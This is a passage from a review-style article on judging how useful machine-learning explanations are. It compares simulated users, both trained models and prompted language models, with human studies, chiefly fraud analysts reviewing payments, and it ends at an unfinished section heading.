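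The researcher's choice of limits for the simulated user therefore matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues describe one agent who sees only a noisy version of the case, as a hurried analyst might, and who gains if the outcome is easier to infer from the explanation than from the features. Another has sound beliefs but chooses erratically, and gains if the explanation helps in judging when the prediction is right. An agent who does not know how features, predictions and outcomes are related gains only if the explanation directly gives something like the probability that the prediction is correct. A neural network trained on a thousand labelled cases does not obviously share any of these limits, and an explanation may improve its score by easing difficulties that an analyst does not have.

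### What a high score shows

If a simulated user does reliably better on new cases with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains a signal that this learner can extract. One such result is enough to establish this, provided the control condition is right. In fraud detection, for example, a learner that receives SHAP scores can reconstruct the model's fraud score by adding them to the model's average output. If the control condition omits the fraud score, the whole gain may come from that score.

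The signal may also exist only in the researcher's dataset. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) discusses a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as important, partly because crowd workers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels. Highlighting that word could help a simulated user tested on the same collection, but not someone checking reviews of hotels in Boston.

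A high score is much weaker evidence that people will use the signal. Guo and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers one account of how good information can fail to help people, or even make their decisions worse. It proves that, for squared error and some similar measures of loss, the benefit of AI assistance equals the added value of the information minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty is the average distance between the best action and the one the person takes.

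Amin and colleagues' main example is correlation neglect, in which people treat a recommendation as independent evidence when it draws on facts they have already considered. An analyst might grow suspicious over mismatched addresses, see a high fraud score based on the same mismatch, and count the mismatch twice. In a simple case of their model, the person's evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge, and the AI's signal duplicates that evidence. The signal then adds no value, and double-counting raises the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.56 (in units of the initial variance). They study recommendations, but an explanation seems at least as likely to repeat what the analyst has already seen.

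People may also miss differences that a trained model could use. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted an AI's decisions from explanations of varying correctness. Reducing correctness from 100% to 70% or 55% made their predictions worse, with scores clustering around chance at both lower levels. A model trained on enough examples might well have distinguished those two conditions.

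A simulation may rank explanations in the same order as people do even when its scores are wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for participants, shows that the order of two explanations is guaranteed to match if the simulation's errors on them differ by less than the human averages do. In forward simulation, SimEvals overstated human accuracy by about 18 points in every condition, so the order and even the gaps matched. In the furniture task, it overstated accuracy by 23.5 points with SHAP and 11.7 with no explanation, which reversed their order. Researchers need human results to measure these errors, so they cannot tell from a simulation alone whether its ranking will hold for people.

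### What a low score leaves open

If an explanation makes no difference to the simulated user, it may contain nothing useful, or the user may have failed to learn from it, as LightGBM did in the furniture task with 16 examples. Guo and colleagues describe a similar failure in an experiment on detecting whether a small language model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations were plain-language descriptions of features found in the model's internal activity, and the simulated user was another language model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers estimated that three features supplied nearly all the available information, but descriptions of those three raised Qwen's accuracy by only about two points, and descriptions of five raised it by about four.

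A simulated user can do worse with an explanation than without it. An ideal agent never does, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the theory of usable information to test datasets, requires learners to be able to ignore information in this way. But a model trained on a few dozen examples may find chance patterns in the extra columns and lose accuracy. That loss is a reason to try more training data or another learner before blaming the explanation. With people, the explanation itself may make decisions worse, as it does for the analyst who reads it backwards.

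A third possibility is that the signal is useful only to someone with knowledge that the simulation lacks. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that once a person has seen the prediction, an explanation derived only from the model cannot help them understand the right answer or the model's errors better unless they know something about the task. They imagine an alien who knows no human language sorting articles by topic. If the system highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates the word with sport but, unlike a human reader, cannot judge whether it should. People can recognise that a model relies on something irrelevant, or has a relationship the wrong way round, and so suspect that the prediction is wrong.

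In the same authors' experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers prevented them from using their intuitions about the task. They also agreed more often when the explanation fitted those intuitions. The authors acknowledge that this supports the theorems without testing them directly. A trained-model user is better placed than the alien because it learns something from labelled examples about when the model is wrong. But it cannot learn from them that a particular delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder if the data doesn't record it.

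In some cases, outside knowledge accounts for almost all of a signal's value. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases, wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and draw on independent evidence. After one positive flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. After two, it is 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, the AI's flag would have no value in a simulation that used it alone, although it could be very valuable to the doctor.

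People sometimes improve with material that contains no signal. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words by their LIME scores raised accuracy by 10 points (interval 7 to 13), and highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (interval 3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the review, so the gain must have come from something else in that condition, perhaps closer reading or a greater willingness to follow the model. A simulated user trained on the randomly highlighted reviews would probably have shown no gain from the highlights.

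A negative result is more convincing when it comes from the task rather than the explanation. If R(V) − R(∅) is small even with every feature shown, using the features better can't help much. If it is large but people's unaided decisions already capture most of what the explanations reveal, the explanations can add little. In the hotel experiment, unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A second reanalysis covered an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews. The explanations added almost nothing to what participants' own decisions already reflected, and their measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure, though they made the comparison after the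 results were known.

### Whether simulation sets an upper bound

R(V) is the expected payoff of an ideal agent using only V, and no decision-maker limited to V can exceed it. Guo, Wu and colleagues point out that this theorem holds however people decide. The limit also applies to a trained model, so the simulated user's score and the human score both fall at or below R(V). The theorem doesn't show that the human score must be at or below the model's, so it doesn't make the simulated user's score an upper bound on human benefit, even though a program doesn't get tired or skip the explanation.

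People sometimes outperform simulated users. Nofshin and colleagues' participants beat the decision tree at finding forbidden features, and the participants in *CoAX* who saw attributions beat every trained model. In their discussion of SimEvals, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still learn better than machines in many domains, where a simulated user would fail to measure an explanation's usefulness. So the bound requires a learner that comes close to the best possible performance on the material. A researcher can make this plausible by training several kinds of learner on plenty of data and finding that they level off at the same accuracy, but that accuracy is still only an estimate of the best possible.

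The bound also fails if people have relevant information that the learner lacks. Guo and colleagues propose a check in which the researcher gives an ideal agent people's unaided decisions as well as the model's inputs. If the agent's best payoff rises, people must have private information, and the higher payoff becomes the new bound. The check is sensible, but it can miss knowledge that never changes an unaided decision. The doctor in the rare-disease example would never treat on one flag, so the record would show the same decision for every patient and the check would miss what the doctor knows. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions would reveal it.

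With images and text, every case may be unique, and an ideal agent fitted to the data can then look up each answer, making its estimated payoff perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and calculating the best payoff for the groups. But grouping discards detail, and people who see the original image or text may beat a benchmark calculated without that detail. They therefore advise showing participants the grouped material too. They could not do this in their reanalyses because the original participants had read full reviews, so those benchmarks are not strict bounds.

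Even a correct bound applies to the level of performance, not the improvement, and only for the payoff and mix of cases used to calculate it. In the fraud example, nobody who relies on the explanation alone can average more than 0.8, but the analyst who had been guessing gained 0.3 from an explanation worth 0.2. The most that people can gain is R(V) minus their unaided performance. A simulation doesn't measure unaided performance, but a pilot study without explanations, which Guo and colleagues recommend, would. If the merchant's analysts already averaged 0.75, and the best learners levelled off at 0.8 when given everything on the screen, no explanation of that material could be expected to add more than about 0.05, unless the analysts knew something that was not on the screen.

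## Prompting a language model to answer as the user

A trained-model user learns its task from labelled cases and sees only numbers. An LLM user is an already trained language model that receives the study as text and replies in text, so it can make decisions, rate explanations and state its confidence. It also reads the instructions. In the SimEvals furniture task, their wording misled many pilot participants but could not affect the trained model. The main drawback of an LLM user is that it already knows about the subject, and perhaps the study, so it may answer correctly without any help from the explanation.

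LLM users are also very cheap. The comparison of explanation methods in *ConSim* covers 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

### Turning a study into prompts

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley print their prompts in full in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. In one of their tasks, the participant judges from census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000, with help from a model's prediction. Each prompt starts with an instruction to pretend to be a study participant "with some technical machine learning knowledge". It then lists the names of the features, the possible answers and five solved examples, which replace the practice round, followed by the new case with the model's prediction and the explanation. A LIME explanation becomes a line of text that gives each feature's contribution as a number. The prompt ends with a request to reason step by step and to put the answer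 between markers so that a script can find it.

To adapt this to the fraud desk, a researcher would replace the census records with payments, write one prompt per condition, identical except for the explanation, and decide what the simulated analyst remembers. People carry over what they learn from one case to the next, while a language model has only the current prompt unless the software adds the earlier exchanges to it. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reduces a study to two operations, one that shows material and one that asks a question. Both add to the participant's memory by default, but the researcher can keep a question out of it so that asking for a rating doesn't influence the next decision. When twelve social scientists used the software to rebuild published studies they knew, it flagged 98 details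 as missing, unclear or contradictory, which suggests that replicating a study from its published paper usually means adapting it.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers run each prompt many times and average the answers. It is tempting to count each run as a participant, but the variance of human answers y has two components:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | person)] + Var(E[y | person]).

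The left-hand term is each person's inconsistency from one occasion to another, and the right-hand term is the difference between people. At best, repeating one prompt reproduces the inconsistency. A thousand runs estimate the language model's own average very precisely but do not measure how much analysts differ. Kenny and colleagues estimate that 100 runs recover about 93% of pairwise comparisons and 300 runs about 97%, but these percentages measure agreement with the same model's full results, not with people's.

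Small changes in a prompt's wording may have little effect. When the same researchers replaced one to five words in each prompt with near-synonyms, GPT-5 mini's most common answer changed in only 2 of 150 cases. They tested one model on one task.

### The first replication of an explanation study

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to repeat a user study of explanations with LLMs as the users. The original experiment, by Celar and Byrne, was about an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In half the conditions, the app instead predicted whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The app's explanations either named a cause of the prediction or described a change that would have reversed it. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, then predicted the app's output for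 16 new cases without explanations and said how confident they were.

The seven language models were GPT-4o Mini, two Mistral models, and two sizes each of Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2 (7B and 72B). All are now well behind the best models. The prompts were one or two sentences long and gave the model no persona. Some runs kept the earlier exchanges in memory, and others treated each case separately. The researchers either counted every run as a participant or averaged several runs with the same order of cases into one "LLM-user".

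For each of the three measures, the original analysis tested the effects of familiarity, explanation type, and their interaction, giving nine results in total. Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini did best, each reproducing six. Qwen matched all three results for prediction and three of the six for helpfulness and confidence. Confidence was the hardest measure for all the models. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that a language model asked about its confidence gives the most probable reply, which does not measure its certainty.

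Six out of nine is a modest score for the best of seven models. Some matches may mean little, because a simulated user that ignores the explanations will reproduce any result in which explanations made no difference. Averaging runs raised agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons and never lowered it, but it also removes variation, which makes small effects easier to detect. The number of runs behind each simulated user can therefore change the conclusion, and nothing about human participants determines the right number. Llama 8B agreed with people more often than Llama 70B, so larger models were not reliably better. Celar and Byrne published their results in 2023, so the models may have been trained on them.

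### Five human studies and 14 models

Kenny and colleagues extended the approach to five human studies and 14 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They compared only how the explanations ranked, partly because large replications of social-science experiments had found that language models reproduce main effects better than exact averages.

Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If d is the difference between an explanation's positions in the two rankings, and n is the number of explanations, then without ties

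ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

| Purpose of the explanations | Human result to reproduce | Average ρ (95% interval) | Models above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Order of six ways to present a film recommendation, by people's stated likelihood of seeing the film | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) | 14 |
| Teaching | Counterfactual explanations taught a rule best, then causal ones, then none | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) | 13 |
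| Reliance | AI advice with similar past cases worked best, then no advice, then advice with feature attributions | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) | 14 |
| Model improvement | A combined dashboard helped most, then one about the data, then one about the model | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) | 12 |
| Recourse | Rejected loan applicants were less willing to make costlier changes | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 14 |
| Overall | | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.67) | 14 |

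Individual models' average scores ranged from 0.31 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.88 (GPT-5 mini). Capability predicted the ranking poorly, as Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 0.63.

The recourse figure measures something different from the others. The researchers didn't have the original materials, so they generated 200 new plans for changing a rejected loan application and correlated each model's stated willingness with the plan's cost. This tests whether willingness falls as cost rises, as it did for people, but not whether a model and a person would rank the same plans alike. People's willingness correlated only moderately with cost, so a model that scores 0.76 may follow cost more strictly than people do, and isn't necessarily closer to them than a model that scores 0.5.

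The reliance study takes its human ranking from a 2023 experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues on intuition and reliance. Its simulation has the same problem as the anaesthesiologist experiment, because the control condition lacks the AI's advice as well as the explanation.

### Why a ranking can survive inaccurate answers

Let μ_H(i) be people's average score with explanation i, and let μ_M(i) be the language model's. The model's error on that explanation is ε(i) = μ_M(i) − μ_H(i). For two explanations i and j, subtracting gives

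μ_M(i) − μ_M(j) = [μ_H(i) − μ_H(j)] + [ε(i) − ε(j)].

Suppose people do better with explanation i, so the first bracket is positive. If the second bracket is smaller in magnitude, the left side is also positive. The model therefore preserves the order whenever its errors on the two explanations differ by less than the gap in human performance, however large the errors are.

Suppose analysts are right on 70% of payments with SHAP and 66% with LIME, a gap of four points. If an LLM user scores 90% and 88%, its scores are 20 and 22 points too high. These errors differ by two points, less than the human gap, so SHAP stays ahead. If the LLM user scores 88% and 90% instead, the errors are 18 and 24 points. They differ by six points, more than the human gap, and LIME comes out ahead. A difference in errors smaller than the human gap is sufficient to preserve the order but not necessary, because a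 larger difference also preserves it when it favours the explanation that people do better with.

Kenny and colleagues argue that a language model's errors may be similar across conditions and so cancel out when the conditions are compared. Checking this requires human results, as it did for SimEvals. Statistical calibration also requires human data, because it uses a sample of human answers to correct simulated estimates.

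As expected, more of the 14 models ordered a pair of conditions correctly when the relative gap between the human averages was larger (ρ = 0.54 across 26 pairs), although many of the pairs share a condition and so are not independent. This pattern limits the method's practical value, because a small pilot study with people could also detect a large gap.

### How strong the agreement is

Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which can be ranked in six orders. The correlations of those orders with the human order are 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, so a model that ranked at random would score above zero half the time and perfectly a sixth of the time. In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models had perfect scores, where chance would produce two or three, so the models' agreement with the human order was probably not just luck. But their results are not independent, because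 the models answered the same questions and are likely to have overlapping training data.

A single model's score of 0.5 is weak evidence because it means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places in the ranking. If they are the top two, the simulation ranks the wrong condition first. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5 on reliance.

Kenny and colleagues resampled only the language models' answers, so the intervals in the table also leave out uncertainty in the human rankings. In the teaching study, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. These conditions are about two points apart, and their order might well change if the human study were repeated. A model that matches this ranking perfectly has matched one sample of people, and the intervals would be wider if they included the variation between samples.

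The only study with professionals produced some of the least certain agreement. In the original experiment, 70 healthcare workers adjusted the training data of a diabetes model using one of three dashboards. Only five of the 14 language models had intervals entirely above zero, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.5. Coarse measurement was part of the difficulty, because the researchers scored each adjustment on 116 patients and one extra correct prediction moved accuracy by 0.86 points. They also audited the fourth of five attempts in 420 runs, of which 40 had set a new best score, 19 of them by exactly one patient. About a fifth of the responses contradicted the numbers or rules in the prompt. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence about the fraud desk, since the healthcare workers were improving a model and not deciding about patients. None of the five studies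 has professionals making their usual decisions with an explanation in front of them.

In a second version of the reliance study, participants inferred a person's profession from a short biography. The models were already so accurate without explanations that the explanations had little room to improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of the main results. They also left out a second measure of cost in the recourse study, a decision they describe as post hoc. Both exclusions have sensible reasons, but they may somewhat inflate the overall 0.65.

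Memorised data is another possible source of agreement. The human teaching study used a well-known formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers gave the language models an invented rule with unnamed variables instead. For the film study, they asked GPT-4o to recall the published rating of each explanation, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (r = 0.21). They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out memorisation, but add that memorised answers to individual cases would raise accuracy equally in every condition. That seems right as long as accuracy isn't already near its maximum, but it doesn't cover memorised findings. A model that has learned from the literature that people like a certain kind of explanation could rate that kind highly without otherwise resembling a user.

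### Language models as judges of explanations

Researchers also use language models to test whether explanations help predict another model's outputs. *ConSim* does this for concept-based explanations, which describe a prediction in terms of broader themes found inside the model. The language model sees examples of a classifier's outputs with explanations, then predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts. The new texts come without explanations because these could reveal the answer.

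GPT-4o-mini showed no detectable benefit from the explanations when the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon". It seems to have answered from the text and ignored the explanations. Explanations clearly helped when the classes were renamed "Class_0" and so on. Someone testing fraud explanations could hide the meaning of the labels in the same way, but the simulated user's task would then be less like the analyst's.

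GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models ranked the explanation methods similarly, so the ranking doesn't depend on one language model, but the three models could share a bias. *ConSim* cites the replication by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues as showing high correlations with human performance, which is generous given that six of nine results matched. In its limitations section, *ConSim* is more careful and says there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

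Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared LLM judges with 28 human volunteers. GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer, and participants predicted its answer to a related question. People were right 63.4% of the time with explanations and 61.4% without, a difference of 14 predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. The explanations mostly raised people's confidence, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

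The LLM judges appeared to benefit far more than people did. Averaged over explanations from GPT-4 and two other models, accuracy rose by about 31 points for the weaker of two judges and 15 points for the stronger. Some of this gain may come from the scoring. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also recorded how often the judges guessed, so the score probably counts a refusal to guess as an error, and explanations may have made the judges more likely to answer. People had to guess every time. With or without explanations, an LLM judge and a person made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who saw only the judges' results would have greatly overestimated how much these explanations help people.

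Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a related paper without human participants, suggests why judges can gain so much. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about one question raised the share of exact matches on another by 18 to 24 percentage points. But reasoning from a different model often helped nearly as much. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama and 18.2 on average for predicting the other two. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, not about the model being explained.

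The results also depended on which model simulated the user. Naming the most influential sentence helped GPT-5-mini by 10 to 17 points. When the researchers instead followed Pruthi and colleagues and trained a small student model on the explanations, only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently.

A language model can also rate explanations directly. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a Mistral model and 38 people to classify irises from their measurements and to rate statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." They required the language models to give a score even when there was no explanation. They conclude that language models can assess explanations on subjective measures but cannot yet replace people. It isn't clear what a model's agreement with a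 statement about trust would measure beyond its prediction of what people would write.

### LLM users beside real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed comparisons of LLM users with real ones. It concerns online customer service and involves no explanations. Both kinds of user had the same tasks, such as returning an order, and dealt with the same AI agent. The real users came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups.

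The agent's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which language model played the customer. Across six levels of difficulty, success with simulated customers differed from success with American participants by 15.1 points on average. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on errands where the simulated customers had always failed, and 39.0% of the time on errands where the simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this gap arises because the researchers graded difficulty by the simulated customers' results over only five runs. An errand that failed all five times may have done so partly by bad luck and would probably have looked easier in another five runs, but bad luck cannot easily account for a gap of 30 points.

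The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The average difference was 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Similarly, LLM users could resemble a merchant's experienced analysts more than its new ones, and a single average would not show this.

The simulated customers were more polite than real ones, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real customers. They also seem to have followed their instructions more closely. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failures with real customers and 40% of those with simulated customers to the customer alone. This difference is worrying for research on explanations, because the results depend heavily on whether people read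 what is on the screen. An LLM user processes the whole prompt every time, while an analyst late in a shift may only glance at the score.

### Prompting for expertise

The obvious way to imitate a fraud analyst is to name the profession in the prompt. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an LLM user with an expert persona responds to explanations as real experts do. The closest is the diabetes task in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, whose prompt begins by assigning the role of "a medical professional". Agreement was uncertain, and the role was never removed from the prompt for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the persona helped.

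Research on personas in other tasks gives little reason to assume that it would. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some gains in reasoning and no reliable improvement in answering factual questions. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical language models on deciding how urgently patients needed care. They added one sentence assigning the model the role of an emergency physician or nurse. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on emergency cases (patients with a suspected stroke) and fell by about 10 points on routine ones. The persona may simply have made the models more likely to call a case urgent, which is usually right in an emergency department but often wrong elsewhere.

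Finer adjustments to the persona had even less predictable effects. When Abdullahi and colleagues described the physician as bold or cautious, one model called more cases urgent as the cautious physician than as the bold one, and another model did the reverse. A researcher who prompts a model to answer as a cautious fraud analyst therefore can't be sure that its answers will be cautious.

A simulated expert should make the same mistakes as real experts and benefit from an explanation only where they would, so accuracy may also be the wrong target. A persona that makes the model more accurate could make it less like an analyst, particularly if the model can then decide correctly without the explanation. A job title also doesn't give the model the knowledge analysts have gained at a particular company. A direct test would compare how much an explanation improves the persona's decisions and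 real experts' decisions on the same cases. This requires records of experts' decisions both with and without the explanation.

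## Fraud analysts and clinicians: measured decisions compared with simulation

Fraud review is one of the few areas where researchers have measured professionals' decisions with and without explanations and then simulated the same study. The same three fraud analysts took part in two experiments at the online merchant. The two experiments had opposite results for the fraud score, but their results for explanations differed less than later accounts suggest.

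### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 past payments with fraud scores in the range that the merchant sends for review, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 with only the payment data, 200 with the fraud score as well, and 300 with explanations from each of LIME, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP for decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The analysts could only approve or reject each payment.

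Accuracy fell from 62.0% with the data alone to 51.0% with the score. With explanations, it was between 56.5% and 59.7%. The fall was significant at the 10% level the researchers had chosen (p = 0.08), but the partial recovery was not. Amarasinghe and colleagues later mistakenly described the recovery as statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned their samples to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of six to nine points. The effects on speed were clearer. The score cut the average decision time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, and analysts were also faster with explanations than with the data alone.

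An accuracy of 51% is about what an analyst would get by approving every payment, since half were legitimate. When the analysts could see the score, they approved roughly 77% of payments, presumably because they were used to fraud being much rarer.

### Counting errors in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts, the only ones available. They kept the real fraud rate of about 15%, let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments per condition. They added two placebo conditions to the two baselines (data only, and data with the score) and the three explanation methods. One placebo listed random features and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

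They also replaced accuracy with Percent Dollar Regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Let F be the total value of the frauds approved, R the total value of the honest payments rejected, and H the total value of all honest payments. Then

PDR = [αF + (β + δλ)R] / [(1 + λ)H].

Here α is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of its value, β is the chance that a rejected customer abandons the purchase, δ is the chance that the customer never returns, and λ is the customer's future worth as a multiple of the payment. The researchers set α = 3, β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and λ = 3, based on the merchant's data and talks with the analysts. A missed fraud therefore costs three times its value, and a wrongly rejected payment costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value.

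If three of 20 payments of $100 are fraudulent, perfect decisions would earn 17 × $400 = $6,800, counting future purchases. An analyst who catches every fraud but rejects three honest customers is 85% accurate and loses $240, a regret of 3.5%. An analyst whose only mistake is approving one fraud is 95% accurate but loses $300, a regret of 4.4%. If that fraud had been for $1,000, the regret would have been 44%.

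| Material shown | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second | Frauds caught, second | Regret, second | Seconds per payment, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
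| With random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Measuring regret changed the conclusion about the score. Adding the score raised accuracy by nearly six points (p = 0.03) but hardly changed regret, because the analysts rejected fewer honest customers but caught no more fraud, and missed fraud is the more expensive error. Accuracy is a poor guide here because approving every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Approving every payment would give a regret of about 13% if fraudulent and honest payments were of similar size.

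The choice of metric mattered less for explanations. No explanation method differed significantly from the score alone in either accuracy or regret, so the second experiment would have found no benefit with either measure. The two measures still ranked LIME very differently, with the highest accuracy in the table and the worst regret.

The metric does not account for the contrast with the first experiment either. If the analysts' error rates from 2021 had applied to payments of equal size with 15% fraud, regret would have been 11.6% with the data only, 13.8% with the score, and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations. The score would still have done harm, and explanations would still have undone most of it. Either the analysts behaved differently in the two experiments, or chance produced one of the patterns. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud will do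 badly when half the payments are fraudulent. This probably explains the low accuracy in 2021, but it is less clear why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other.

### What the explanations cost

The analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone, by about 16 seconds per payment with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Irrelevant features slowed them by 11 seconds. The averages appear to include ten minutes for each escalated payment, to represent the senior colleague's time. If so, most of the 28 seconds saved by the score came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments. Escalations explain only about six of SHAP's 16 extra seconds, and the analysts presumably spent the rest reading.

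Analysts also caught fewer frauds with explanations, about 39%, compared with 49% when they saw only the score. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the gap amounts to seven or eight payments and was not significant. But missed fraud is the expensive error, so it would be premature to call the explanations harmless. Analysts said they were more confident with real explanations, although their decisions were no better.

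With three participants, the researchers could not give different people different material, so they randomly assigned payments to conditions. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, with SHAP the first explanation and the placebos last, so the effect of the material is mixed with the effect of practice. By the time the placebos appeared, the analysts may have learned to skip the explanation box, which would make SHAP look slower than it would be after months of use.

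In the longer version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues report informal interviews that support this suspicion. One analyst found explanations useful for pointing to parts of the data, but considered them carefully only if they kept agreeing with experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read and double-checked them all. Analysts would probably skip some of this checking in live work, so the measured delay may be somewhat too large.

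The interviews also cast doubt on any fixed measure of regret, because managers change an analyst's goals with the client and the season. The acceptable speed is different on Black Friday, for example. The researchers tried many other cost settings, with a missed fraud costing between one and six times its value, and found no significant difference in regret under any of them. The result is therefore robust to the choice of costs, but it still rests on a small number of frauds.

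### The simulated version

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin and colleagues asked whether a simulation would have given the merchant the same answer. They ran SimEvals with 1,000 training payments and 500 test payments per condition. In each explanation condition, the test payments were the ones the analysts had judged with that explanation. They trained a random forest on the 112 transaction features, the fraud score and, except in the no-explanation control, the six attributions. Lower regret is better, and brackets show 90% intervals.

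| Condition | Fraud model alone | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% (7.5 to 12.1) | 7.1% (5.4 to 8.7) | 10.0% (8.1 to 11.9) |
| LIME | 16.4% (9.9 to 22.6) | 10.3% (6.1 to 13.1) | 11.6% (8.7 to 14.5) |
| SHAP | 10.9% (7.8 to 14.2) | 8.1% (5.2 to 10.5) | 9.7% (7.8 to 11.6) |
| Score, no explanation | 13.3% (8.2 to 17.2) | 9.7% (4.7 to 12.7) | 9.2% (6.8 to 11.2) |

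Martin and colleagues point out that the intervals overlap in both columns. They conclude that the simulation agrees with the human study, since neither showed that any explanation beats the control. They also conclude that running the simulation first could have helped the researchers choose better candidates.

In the simulation, TreeInterpreter and SHAP lowered regret by 2.6 and 1.6 points compared with the control, but the point estimates for the analysts were slightly worse with both methods than with the control. Someone who had followed the simulated ranking would have chosen TreeInterpreter, which by these estimates did not improve the analysts' decisions.

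Two small studies can easily agree in finding no difference, even when real differences exist. If each study had a 30% chance of detecting them, both would miss them about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and would appear to agree even if the real effects ran in opposite directions. The human result is also imprecise on its own. If the conditions are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference in regret between SHAP and the score alone runs from roughly 2.4 points better to 3.4 points worse with SHAP, which means SHAP could have cut the analysts' regret by a quarter or raised it by a third.

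LIME did worst with both the simulated user and the analysts, but this may be because the LIME payments were also the hardest for the fraud model, whose regret on them was 16.4%. Measured as an improvement on the fraud model, LIME did best with both the simulated user (6.1 points) and the analysts (4.8), while TreeInterpreter and SHAP did worse than the control with both. However, subtracting the same noisy figures from both sets of results makes them look more alike whether or not the simulated user and the analysts really agree. The published results aren't enough to tell whether they do.

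A simulation could have avoided this problem because a program, unlike an analyst, can judge a payment afresh after seeing it in another condition. Testing the no-explanation simulated user on each explanation's set of 500 payments would have removed the differences in difficulty with almost no extra work.

### Whether the simulated user used the explanations

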